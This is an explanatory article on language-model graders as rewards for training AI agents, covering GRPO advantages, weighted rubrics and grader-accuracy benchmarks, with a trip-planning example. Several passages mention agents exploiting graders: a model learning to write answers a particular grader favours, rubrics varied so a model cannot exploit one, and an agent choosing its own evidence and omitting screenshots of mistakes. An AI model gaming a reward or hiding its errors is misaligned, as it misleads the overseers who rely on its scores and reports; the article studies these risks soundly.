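# Language-model graders as reward signals for AI agents on long tasks

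## Background: from a grade to a change in the agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reasons in text, calls tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and reads what they return, until it gives a final answer. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure makes the attempts with higher scores more likely to recur. The score for each attempt is called the reward. A program can compute the reward for some tasks, but not for many others. For those, developers have a second language model, the grader, read the attempt and give it a score, which is used as the reward. Training then makes the agent more likely to do whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not the grader is right.

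### A three-day trip

Trip planning is a convenient example because researchers have trained agents on it both with programs and with graders. One request in TravelPlanner, a benchmark that Xie and colleagues published in 2024, is to plan a three-day trip for one person from Washington to Myrtle Beach on 13–15 March 2022, with a budget of $1,400. The agent has six search tools, which look up cities, flights, distances, restaurants, attractions and places to stay in a stored database. The flight table alone has about 3.8 million entries. A commercial assistant might also have tools for making bookings, which are harder to undo than searches.

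In one possible attempt, the agent searches for a flight out, then a flight back. It looks for a room, finds that the cheapest has a three-night minimum when the traveller needs two nights, and picks another. It adds up the costs, gets $1,460, goes back to find a cheaper flight, and finally writes a day-by-day itinerary. The full record of these steps is the trajectory. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, write it as a sequence (q, τ_1, a_1, o_1, …, τ_T, a_T), where q is the request, τ_t the agent's reasoning at step t, a_t its action and o_t the tool's reply. The last action, a_T, is the itinerary.

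The 1,198 successful trajectories collected from a strong model averaged 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). That is short for an agent, since other tasks take dozens or hundreds of steps. But early choices in planning a trip still constrain later ones, which is the defining property of a long-horizon task. For example, choosing an expensive flight in the second step can leave too little money for a room in the sixth, so the plan fails several steps after the mistake.

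### Learning from rewards

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action. Suppose that after finding an outbound flight, the policy checks the return fare immediately in one out of five attempts and moves on to hotels in the rest. If the attempts with the early check stay within budget more often, they earn higher rewards on average, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the early check more common. At this stage, the agent learns only from its own attempts and their rewards, without being shown a correct itinerary.

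The effect can be large. Before Wu and colleagues trained it, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 0.1% of TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. Its success rate rose to 19.7% after it learned to imitate successful trajectories, and then to 62.8% after reinforcement learning. Kimi-K2.5, a leading general-purpose model without this training, succeeded on 11.8%.

### Verifiers and graders

Those rewards came from a verifier, a program that checks a result. TravelPlanner has eight commonsense rules (such as not repeating a restaurant and using only hotels and flights in the database) and five kinds of constraint that a request may include, such as a budget or a ban on flying. A plan succeeds only if it breaks none of them. *Planner-R1* (2025) uses the same benchmark and gives a reward of one if the plan succeeds and zero otherwise.

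Code can express all these rules because the database is closed and every request draws its constraints from a fixed list. For example, a program can add up the total cost and check whether a restaurant's name appears twice. The program still needs structured input. *Planner-R1* makes the agent write its plan in a fixed machine-readable format, while Wu and colleagues let the agent write prose and use another language model to convert it before the program applies the rules.

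Most real requests are less clearly defined than this. No program can test whether a weekend plan will suit somebody's elderly parents. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates mathematics and code, where a known answer or a test can verify the result, from open-ended tasks such as personal travel plans and research reports, which rarely have a single right solution and whose quality depends on trade-offs. Customer service falls in between. A database check can confirm that a refund went through, but not whether the agent explained the terms fairly.

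For tasks like these, developers use a grader. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2025) used one in *DeepTravel* to train an agent that plans trips for business customers of DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, a set of written criteria (a rubric) and had it decide whether each itinerary was feasible and matched what the search tools had returned. The reward was again 1 or 0, and the training algorithm handles it exactly as it would a verifier's, but the reward now comes from a model's judgment. On a sample of 200 itineraries, the grader's verdicts matched those of human evaluators 82% of the time, and the team estimated that about 7% of the human verdicts were themselves wrong.

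Papers often use "verifier" for both programs and model graders, including Ning and colleagues' paper and *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. The distinction is still worth keeping. A program applies the same test every time, and anyone can read the code to see what it will accept. It can still be wrong. For example, a checker that compares strings will reject "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. A grader handles variation in wording better and can assess qualities that nobody has managed to code. But nobody can simply read a grader's standard from the model, and it may score the same trajectory differently on a second reading.

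Graders took on this role in stages, starting with the learned reward model, a network that developers train on comparisons between answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Developers then began using general language models as graders, given only instructions. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues with formalising that approach through MT-Bench, a test of chat models. Developers first used the graders' verdicts to compare chat models and later, according to *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026), as rewards in reinforcement learning. Researchers then turned to agent trajectories, for which Pan and colleagues proposed an automatic evaluator in 2024. In 2025, Lù and colleagues released AgentRewardBench, which tests graders on 1,302 trajectories of web agents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds 931 human-labelled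 trajectories of agents that operate phones.

### Three formats for a grade

In pointwise grading, the grader reads one trajectory on its own and scores it. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares training set-ups, one of which uses a pointwise score from 1 to 10 as the reward.

In pairwise grading, the grader compares two trajectories for the same request and picks the better one. This preference then has to be turned into a number. One option that Huang and colleagues test is to compare every attempt with every other and use each attempt's share of wins. Another is to compare each attempt with a fixed reference answer from a stronger model and base a two-valued reward on the result.

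A listwise grader reads a whole group of attempts at once. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as picking only the best attempt, whereas OpenPipe's *RULER*, an open-source grading tool, scores each one from 0 to 1.

The formats differ a good deal in the number and length of the readings they require. For eight attempts at the Myrtle Beach trip, pointwise grading takes eight readings. Comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if the grader also sees each pair in reverse order. Zhang and colleagues use both orders because graders can favour a trajectory for its position in the pair. Listwise grading takes a single reading, but at 10,300 tokens per trajectory, that reading is over 80,000 tokens long.

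### From rewards to advantages

A reward of 1 means little by itself. If the request is easy, every attempt may earn it. Training needs to know how much better or worse an attempt did than expected, a quantity called the advantage. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets the expectation from a critic, a second model that learns to predict future reward from any point in the text. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without one. It samples several attempts at the same task from the same policy and takes their average reward as the expectation:

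A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here G is the number of attempts in the group, r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i is that attempt's advantage. The mean is the average of the G rewards, and std is their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. Dividing by std puts the advantages from every group on a common scale.

Take four attempts at the trip, of which only the first produces an acceptable plan.

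| Attempt | Outcome | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meets every requirement | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | costs $1,520 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | breaks the hotel's minimum stay | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | has no return flight | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.75. Dividing by 4 gives 0.1875, whose square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G, as a worked example from Hugging Face does, which makes the advantages +1.5 and −0.5. Apart from rounding, the four advantages add up to zero, as they do in any group.

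*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the update to the model's weights from first principles, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, which only rescales the update. For each token the agent wrote, there is a direction of change in the weights that makes that token more probable in its context. The procedure adds up these directions over the whole attempt, multiplies the sum by the advantage A_i, and averages the results over the group. A positive advantage therefore raises the probability of what the agent wrote in that attempt, and a negative one lowers it. The sum excludes the tools' replies because the agent did not write them. In practice, implementations also limit the size of each update, and they average over tokens in ways that can affect how long the agent's attempts become.

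As Mishra and colleagues stress, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If attempt 1 included a pointless search for museums, that search becomes more likely along with everything else in the attempt. If attempt 4 began with a sensible flight search, that search becomes less likely. Some of these errors should cancel over many groups, since sensible searches also appear in successful attempts, but a single grade after nine tool calls gives little information about which call mattered.

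### Only differences within the group count

The rewards 0.9, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. Subtracting the mean removes any constant that the grader adds to all four scores, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. A lenient grader and a harsh one can therefore have the same effect on the policy. The drawback is that 0.81, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 also gives those advantages, so a difference of 0.01 affects the policy as much as the difference between success and failure. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the advantages in that last group would be only +0.0075 and −0.0025.

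Under GRPO, the gaps between scores matter as well as their order, so OpenPipe's documentation slightly overstates the case when it states that only the relative rankings matter. Scores of 1, 0.9, 0 and 0 give the second attempt an advantage of +0.89, so training encourages it. Scores of 1, 0.1, 0 and 0 rank the four attempts in the same order but give the second an advantage of −0.42, so training discourages it.

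When all the rewards in a group are equal, every difference from the mean is zero and so is every advantage. (The standard deviation is zero too, so implementers usually add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The agent therefore learns nothing from four plans that get the same reward, whether they are all excellent or all hopeless. It learns only from tasks on which its attempts get different rewards, such as those it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

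This explains some of the preparation for training. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight attempts would contain a success. At the 19.7% that the same model reached by imitation, about 83% of groups would contain at least one if all requests were equally hard. They aren't, so the true share is lower. Ning and colleagues also begin with imitation. They drop groups whose rewards hardly vary, and they set aside requests on which every attempt failed, to retry once the policy has improved.

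Partial credit also distinguishes between failures, since a plan that breaks one rule can score higher than a plan that breaks five. Wu and colleagues compared it with an all-or-nothing reward, using models that had first been trained by imitation. The 7-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 62.8% with partial credit and 60.9% with the all-or-nothing reward. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rates were 33.1% and 33.8%. The finer reward therefore added little once imitation had trained the models to succeed some of the time.

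## How a grader turns a trajectory into a score

A language-model grader scores a trajectory by reading it, whereas a program gives partial credit by counting the rules a plan breaks. Before using a grader, the developer must decide which parts of the trajectory it reads, which criteria it applies, what form its verdict takes and how the verdict becomes a reward. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) sorts rubrics for agents along four independent axes, which are roughly what a criterion applies to (evaluation surface), how the check works (verification mechanism), how the result turns into points (scoring semantics) and where the criterion came from (criterion origin).

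### What the grader reads

Grading only the final answer takes the least compute. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, the grader gets the user's question, the finished report and a single criterion, plus supporting evidence if the criterion concerns a fact. A grader that read only the Myrtle Beach itinerary could add up the listed prices and notice a missing return flight. But it would need the tools' replies to tell whether a $180 fare came from the flight database or whether the agent made it up, so Ning and colleagues had their grader compare each itinerary with the search results.

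The whole transcript contains all of this, but it is long, and much of it is likely to be flights and rooms the agent didn't choose. For agents that operate a screen, the record also includes screenshots. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that graders reading fixed logs often struggle with borderline cases, and describes two alternatives. ProRe has a model probe the live environment for evidence, while SmartSnap trains the agent to collect its own screenshots as proof, so that a lightweight grader can look at only those few images. The second approach gives the grader much less to read, but the agent then chooses the evidence for its own grade and may leave out a screenshot that shows a mistake.

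Developers can also give the grader information the agent never saw. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is information on how to solve the task correctly. For the trip, it might be a valid plan that costs $1,350. Comparing a new plan with a known good one is easier than working out whether the request is feasible, but the grader may mark down a good plan because it differs from the known one.

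### From reading to verdict

Developers usually have the grader explain its assessment before it gives a score. Wolfe writes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that this improves accuracy and can take just one extra sentence in the instructions. *DEEPRUBRIC* instead has its grader give only a whole number from 0 to 4, which the training code divides by 4. Other common formats are a yes or no for each criterion and an overall score from 1 to 10. Coarse scales produce ties, so *AgentRM* (2025) shows its grader several trajectories together instead of having it score each one separately.

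Ordinary software then collects the verdict and stores a number, and this step can go wrong without anyone noticing. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined an airline customer service benchmark on which a general-purpose agent trailed a specialised one by 13 points on tasks that involve the database. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that didn't trigger grading, so the software scored only about half of them and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest under the benchmark's own rule, the gap closed.

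The same fault would do more damage in training than on the leaderboards Liu studied. An ungraded trajectory would get a reward of zero and, if other trajectories in its group succeeded, a negative advantage. The agent would learn to avoid that way of ending a conversation even if customers preferred it.

### Adding up a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the arithmetic that several later papers reuse. The grader checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria that the answer meets, divided by the total weight:

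r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Here k is the number of criteria, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the grader finds that criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between tasks with long and short rubrics. A verifier's reward is the special case with one criterion of weight 1, checked by a program.

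Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion by importance and give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls, which are common or serious mistakes, have a weight of 0.9. The team words them positively ("avoids misinformation"), so an answer earns the points by avoiding the mistake.

A rubric for the Myrtle Beach trip might have six criteria. The table applies it to the same four attempts as before.

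| Criterion | Weight | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs at most $1,400 | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Has flights out on 13 March and back on 15 March | 1.0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uses a hotel that accepts two-night stays | 1.0 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Avoids flights, hotels and restaurants that no search returned | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
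| Leaves realistic time for meals and getting around | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Suggests something to do indoors if it rains | 0.3 | no | yes | no | no |
| Weight earned | 4.9 possible | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Reward | | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Advantage | | +1.39 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −1.39 |

Attempt 2 is $120 over budget, yet it has a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. Under the all-or-nothing reward, its advantage was −0.58. The advantage is positive now only because the plan includes a suggestion for a rainy day. Without that, attempt 2 would tie with attempt 3, and both would have an advantage of −0.12. In a weighted sum, small merits can make up for a fault that ruins the plan. A developer could set the reward to zero whenever a plan fails an essential criterion, but early in training that would leave many groups with no successes and nothing to learn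 from.

In Gunjal and colleagues' alternative, the grader gets the whole rubric, with the importance labels, and returns one overall score from 1 to 10. The grader can then give a very low score to an attempt that exceeds the budget, even if it meets every other criterion, but the score doesn't show how the grader weighed the criteria. This method also uses fewer tokens. With eight attempts and six criteria, separate checks take 48 readings, or nearly 500,000 tokens if the grader reads full trajectories of average length. Giving each attempt an overall score takes eight readings and about 82,000 tokens.

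### What *Rubrics as Rewards* found

The team compared these methods on about 20,000 questions in medicine and about 20,000 in science. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question, working from a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered each question 16 times, GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and GRPO used the grades to update Qwen.

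The overall score with a rubric worked best. Compared with a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric, it improved results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the improvement was up to 7%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so part of that gain may come from the trained model learning to write answers that this grader scores highly. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key, which makes its smaller gain more convincing. The weighted sum did somewhat worse than the overall score, and Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle. Using the same generic rubric for every question also did worse because it missed what individual questions required.

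A smaller experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Training on scores from a grader with neither gave 23.9%. Either one alone raised the result by about 8 points, to 31.7% with a reference answer and 32.0% with a rubric written without the reference. A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer raised it by 12 points, to 35.9%. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, so the model-written ones were no worse.

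None of these experiments involved agents. The model wrote single answers within a context of 3,584 tokens, about a third the length of an average trip-planning trajectory, and used no tools.

### Criteria that every attempt meets

In the trip table, all four attempts meet the criterion against including flights, hotels and restaurants that no search returned. The criterion adds 0.9 to each total, which has no effect on the advantages if they are divided by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO doesn't do that division, so the criterion weakens its signal. It raises the total weight from 4.0 to 4.9, which shrinks every difference between rewards by about 18%. The criterion may still be worth keeping, because it will distinguish between attempts if the agent later starts inventing hotels in some of them.

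Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, look for such criteria before training starts. They collect eight sample answers to each request, and whenever more than two of them meet a criterion, a language model splits it into narrower ones. For example, "Leaves realistic time for meals and getting around" might become one criterion about reaching the airport and another about the number of attractions in an afternoon. They then discard criteria that largely repeat others, as well as any that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's. This last filter relies on the strong model's answers being better, so it could remove a valid criterion that the weak model satisfies more often. On average, the rubrics grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

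The team then had GPT-4o choose the better of two answers in 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a test of graders.

| Rubric given to GPT-4o | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0% |
| Split and filtered, overlapping criteria count for less | 73.3% |

Graders did worse with a rubric written without seeing any answers than with no rubric, and worse than chance. Llama 3.1 405B's score fell from 57.4% to 41.5%, and GPT-4o's fell similarly. Letting the rubric's writer see some answers raised GPT-4o's score above its no-rubric level, but on a second test, of human preferences, that change alone left it slightly below that level.

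Ties are a particular problem among good answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, point out that a rubric can easily give an excellent answer and a merely great one the same score. To fix this, they score a pool of answers from stronger models, have a language model identify what separates the top two, add that difference to the rubric, and repeat. Training a model with the refined rubrics instead of the original ones raised its win rate against Qwen3-8B, a comparison model, from 37.2% to 49.6% on finance questions and from 21.7% to 34.4% on health questions. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners. The team chose this set-up to rule out a mismatch in preferences, but it means the win rates measure agreement with GPT-4.1. On HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, the gain was smaller, from 0.300 to 0.351.

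A generic rubric can also strengthen a grader's existing bias. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment in which Meta AI researchers removed sections from published computer-science papers and had graders compare AI-written replacements with the originals. Graders preferred the AI-written text in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the researchers gave a grader a standard rubric, it scored the AI-written section higher every time. This may be because a standard rubric lists qualities, such as clear structure, that a language model puts into every draft.

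### Grading the outcome and grading the process

Most of the trip criteria concern the outcome, in this case the itinerary. A rubric can also cover the process, such as whether the agent checked the return fare before choosing a hotel or ran the same search three times. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward that combines the two, with the most weight on completing the task and less on criteria such as following a style guide and using specific tools.

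Grading only the outcome misses faults that don't appear in the final answer. If an assistant booked a non-refundable room, abandoned it and then wrote a perfect itinerary around a different hotel, the traveller would pay for both, but the mistake would not lower the score. Grading only the outcome also misses good work in failed attempts.

A grader that reads the process can catch the wasted room, but it has to decide which steps were good, which is often harder than judging the result. An orderly series of searches can still end in a plan with no return flight. A rubric that specifies the order of steps may also penalise an agent for a sensible approach that the rubric's writer didn't think of, such as starting with the hotel because rooms are scarce that weekend. Process criteria are therefore safest for steps that matter to the user in themselves, such as a payment.

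Even when the grader reads the process, GRPO gives every token the same advantage. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) objects that this discards information the grader computed while reading. Its method has the grader give a true-or-false verdict on each criterion, then calculates how strongly each token in the answer influenced that verdict. It converts these influences into shares that add up to one and divides the criterion's reward among the tokens by those shares. This requires one extra pass through the grader, which is a frozen copy of the model from before training.

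On ResearchQA, a set of academic questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 68.9 after training with these divided rewards and 65.9 after ordinary GRPO. This test also used single answers. Long tasks pose a further problem because a token's share of the reward reflects its influence on the grader, which may differ from its contribution to the result. Suppose the line "total: $1,350" leads the grader to judge that a travel plan is within budget. That line gets much of the credit, even though a fare search several steps earlier kept the cost down. If the grader reads only the itinerary, the search gets no credit.

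### Graders in two training pipelines

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company combines rule-based checks with graders to train a large general-purpose model. Where a rule can check the solution, as in many reasoning and agent tasks, the rule provides the reward. In addition to these rewards, Moonshot applies graders to the work of chat assistants, coding agents, search agents and agents that produce artefacts. The graders assess qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail, strict instruction following and visual appeal, rather than whether the attempt succeeded. Two programs that both pass their tests can therefore earn different rewards, so the model can still learn from a group of attempts that all succeed. Moonshot uses several rubrics, suited to different kinds of task, to make it harder for the model to exploit any one of them.

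A due-diligence memo or a lawsuit chronology has no existing tests to base a grade on. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) is a company's account of training an agent for this kind of work in finance, law, consulting and operations. Each training task has an environment, an instruction and a way to grade the result, and all the tasks are synthetic.

The company had considered using real users' requests, but these are too ambiguous. If a user asks for the profit margins of the top ten medical technology companies without saying how to rank them, a rubric that assumes revenue would penalise a correct answer that used market value. Expert-written tasks avoid this ambiguity, but the company judged them too expensive to produce in large numbers at a consistent quality.

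Each criterion states one proposition, which the grader marks as met or unmet, and the weighted verdicts combine into the reward. Paper Instruments treats the wording of the criteria as the main problem and illustrates it with a note to a company's board. The board can approve version 7 of a financial forecast now, but lawyers must still clear the wording that outsiders will see. Of six possible notes, three cover both points. A criterion that requires a phrase from one complete note, in a set position, rejects the other two complete notes. One that requires only a useful forecast update accepts all six. The criterion in the actual rubric requires the note to separate what the board can approve now from what still needs legal clearance, and it accepts only the three complete notes.

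The trip rubric has a similar weakness, since "realistic time" leaves the grader to decide what is realistic. Requiring two hours between leaving the hotel and take-off would make the grader more consistent, but it would also reject a good plan with a hotel next to the airport. Paper Instruments argues that reliable grading depends more on setting these boundaries well than on choosing a stronger grader.

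According to Paper Instruments' product page for *Ultramarine 1 Flash*, training raised the score of the starting model, GLM-5.3 Flash, by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks. The largest gain, 7.3 points, was on the company's internal benchmark, and the average gain on the other five was 3.4 points. These results reflect the synthetic tasks and the training as well as the rubrics, so they support the company's view about wording only indirectly. On the internal benchmark, the trained model beat Claude Fable 5 by 59.3 to 57.8 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $8.19 for Fable 5. But Fable 5 led by 63.6 to 57.0 on APEX-Agents, an outside benchmark.

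## How accurate graders are, and why length lowers accuracy

Researchers test a grader by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust more, usually from people who have studied the same trajectories. Accuracy depends heavily on the test. The best grader agreed with human labels about 91% of the time when judging whether an agent had completed a phone task. No grader averaged above 70% on a test of picking the better of two similar trajectories, where guessing would give 50%.

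### Clear successes and failures

The phone tasks come from MobileJudgeBench, the test set in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*. Four agents attempted 289 Android tasks, such as creating a folder or finding the cheapest flight, producing 931 trajectories. Nine graduate students marked the trajectories as successes or failures, with two to four students judging each one separately. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. If their mistakes were independent, that agreement rate would mean each student was right about 94% of the time. About 53% of the trajectories were successes, so a grader that accepted all of them would be right about 53% of the time.

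The team took five grading methods from earlier benchmarks, added a simple one of its own, and ran all six with five language models. The resulting 30 graders were between 76.4% and 90.9% accurate. The simple method gives the model the instruction, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots, spaced evenly through the attempt. It was the most accurate method with three of the five models and came within 1.2 points of the best with the other two. A more elaborate method, which splits the task into sub-goals and looks for each one in turn, scored between 78.1% and 83.7%.

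Graders with similar accuracy can make very different mistakes. The table shows how often three of the 30 graders accepted successful and failed attempts. The last column is calculated from the team's published figures.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, last screen only | 76.4% | 62% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, all screenshots | 80.1% | 98% | 40% |
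| Gemini 3 Flash, simple method | 90.9% | 96% | 15% |

The methods in this table differ as well as the models. To separate the two, the team ran the five borrowed methods with GPT-5-mini and with Qwen, and collected the trajectories that at least four of the five got wrong. GPT-5-mini had 48 of these, and 30 were false negatives, meaning successes that the graders rejected. Qwen had 78, and 71 were false positives, meaning failures that they accepted. Only 22 trajectories were on both lists. The choice of model therefore affects whether an agent in training loses credit for good work or gains it for bad work. (When the same team trained agents with some of these graders, the more accurate ones produced better agents.)

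MobileJudgeBench says little about long tasks, however. Only 12 of its 931 trajectories have more than 48 screenshots.

Its forerunner, *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), reported less favourable results. Six experts labelled the web agents' attempts, and where two people labelled the same attempt, they agreed 89.3% of the time. The paper focused on precision, the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded. The best of the 12 graders was GPT-4o with a precision of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted were failures. It worked from the agent's actions and reasoning and a text outline of the final page. The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers had a precision of 83.8%, but they accepted only 55.9% of the real successes, partly because they rejected correct answers in unexpected wording.

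On MobileJudgeBench, precision ranged from 73.3% to 92.3%. Newer models probably explain part of the improvement, but precision also depends on how often the agent succeeds. A grader that accepts 83% of successes and 15% of failures has a precision of 86% when 53% of attempts succeed, as on MobileJudgeBench, but only 70% when 30% succeed. Success rates in *AgentRewardBench* varied from zero to 55% depending on the agent and the type of task, so the two sets of precision figures are not directly comparable.

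Graders also need to be checked on the task they supply rewards for. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to find and call tools, using Qwen3-235B to grade its answers. The grader gives three verdicts: whether the answer completes everything the user asked for (quality), whether its claims match the tools' results (faithfulness), and whether those results contain enough evidence for the task (utility). On 100 trajectories labelled by people, the grader agreed with the human labels 89% of the time on quality, 83% on faithfulness and 81% on utility. Because the sample is small, each figure has a margin of error of roughly six to eight percentage points.

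An answer earns the full reward only if it passes all three checks, so a mistake on any of them can change the reward. Yue and colleagues don't report how often the grader got all three right, but the separate rates imply that it did so on at least 53 and at most 81 of the 100 trajectories. The tasks were also short, with the trained agent taking fewer than four turns on average.

### Choosing between near-misses

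*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much harder test, Plan-RewardBench, in which the grader must pick the better trajectory in each of 1,171 pairs. The pairs cover planning, recovery from tool errors, refusal of unsafe requests, and requests that the available tools can't help with.

The pairs come from several models' attempts at the same tasks with the same tools. About 70% of the trajectories are ordinary attempts, some with natural mistakes. In another 8%, a program inserted a fault, such as a wrong budget figure or a repeat of a failed call. For the other 22%, a language model made a small change to the text of a high-scoring trajectory but left its tool calls and their results alone. In the Myrtle Beach example, such an edit might keep every search but change the departure in the final plan from 13 March to 14 March.

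Next, language models scored each trajectory three times from 1 to 5, and the team took the median. Large disagreements went to a further review, and the team discarded the cases that stayed unclear. It then paired each high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one. In the closest pairs, the medians differ by one point. The team also controlled for length and formatting, so that a grader couldn't do well just by choosing the longer or tidier trajectory. Finally, a language model compared the two trajectories directly, and the team kept the pair in the benchmark only if this comparison gave the same winner.

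Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.71 for planning to 0.86 for safety, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If the two choices were equally likely, the two people agreed on about 86% of planning pairs and 93% of safety pairs. These figures don't measure how often they agreed with the benchmark's labels, which came from models, so some of the graders' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

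Wang and colleagues tested 21 graders and reward models. They gave each pair in both orders to the ones that compared trajectories directly. The table shows results for five of the general language models on three of the seven groups of pairs, along with each model's average over all seven.

| Grader | Easy single-turn planning | Hard multi-turn planning | Unsafe requests | Average of seven groups |
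|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 84.55% | 68.77% | 55.88% | 69.96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.08% | 47.53% | 78.43% | 69.07% |
| GPT-5 | 83.85% | 45.82% | 84.80% | 68.54% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.56% | 60.21% | 57.35% | 67.40% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 56.60% | 36.23% | 49.51% | 50.67% |

Qwen-Plus had the best average but was barely better than chance on unsafe requests. GPT-5 was the best on unsafe requests but scored only 45.82% on hard multi-turn planning. With 73 pairs in that group, the margin of error is about 11 points, so GPT-5's result is consistent with guessing. But Qwen-Plus scored 23 points higher on the same pairs, which is too large a gap to be chance. General ability doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, also beat GPT-5 on these pairs. One possible factor is that GPT-5 wrote some of the near-miss edits, and a grader may score its own wording higher. Another is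 that the labels reward qualities to which GPT-5 gives little weight.

A published planning pair illustrates the second possibility. The user asks for the total of 5, 10 and 15, has the agent use that total in an equation, and then asks what would happen if the total were 50 instead of 30. In the worse trajectory, the agent calls the addition tool again, although it already has the answer. This one call lowers the score from 5 to 4. The final answer is still complete and accurate, so a grader that checks only whether the user got the right answer has no basis for preferring either trajectory.

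MobileJudgeBench would count both of those trajectories as successes. Its failed attempts mostly went wrong in ordinary ways, and many are easy to recognise. Plan-RewardBench deliberately includes pairs that are easy to confuse, some of which differ only in efficiency or tone. A grader that scores 70% on Plan-RewardBench can therefore be as good as one that scores 91% on MobileJudgeBench. In training, a grader would face both kinds of comparison. Early groups might include an agent that never books a return flight, while later ones might contain four decent itineraries that differ only slightly.

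*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) combined clear labels with near-misses and used much longer recordings. People wrote pairs of similar instructions for desktop computer tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair gave competent-looking work that didn't meet the instruction. The benchmark has 1,373 combinations of an instruction and a recording, with a median of 121 steps. Human reviewers removed 327 of the 850 matched combinations because they couldn't resolve doubts about whether the recording met its own instruction.

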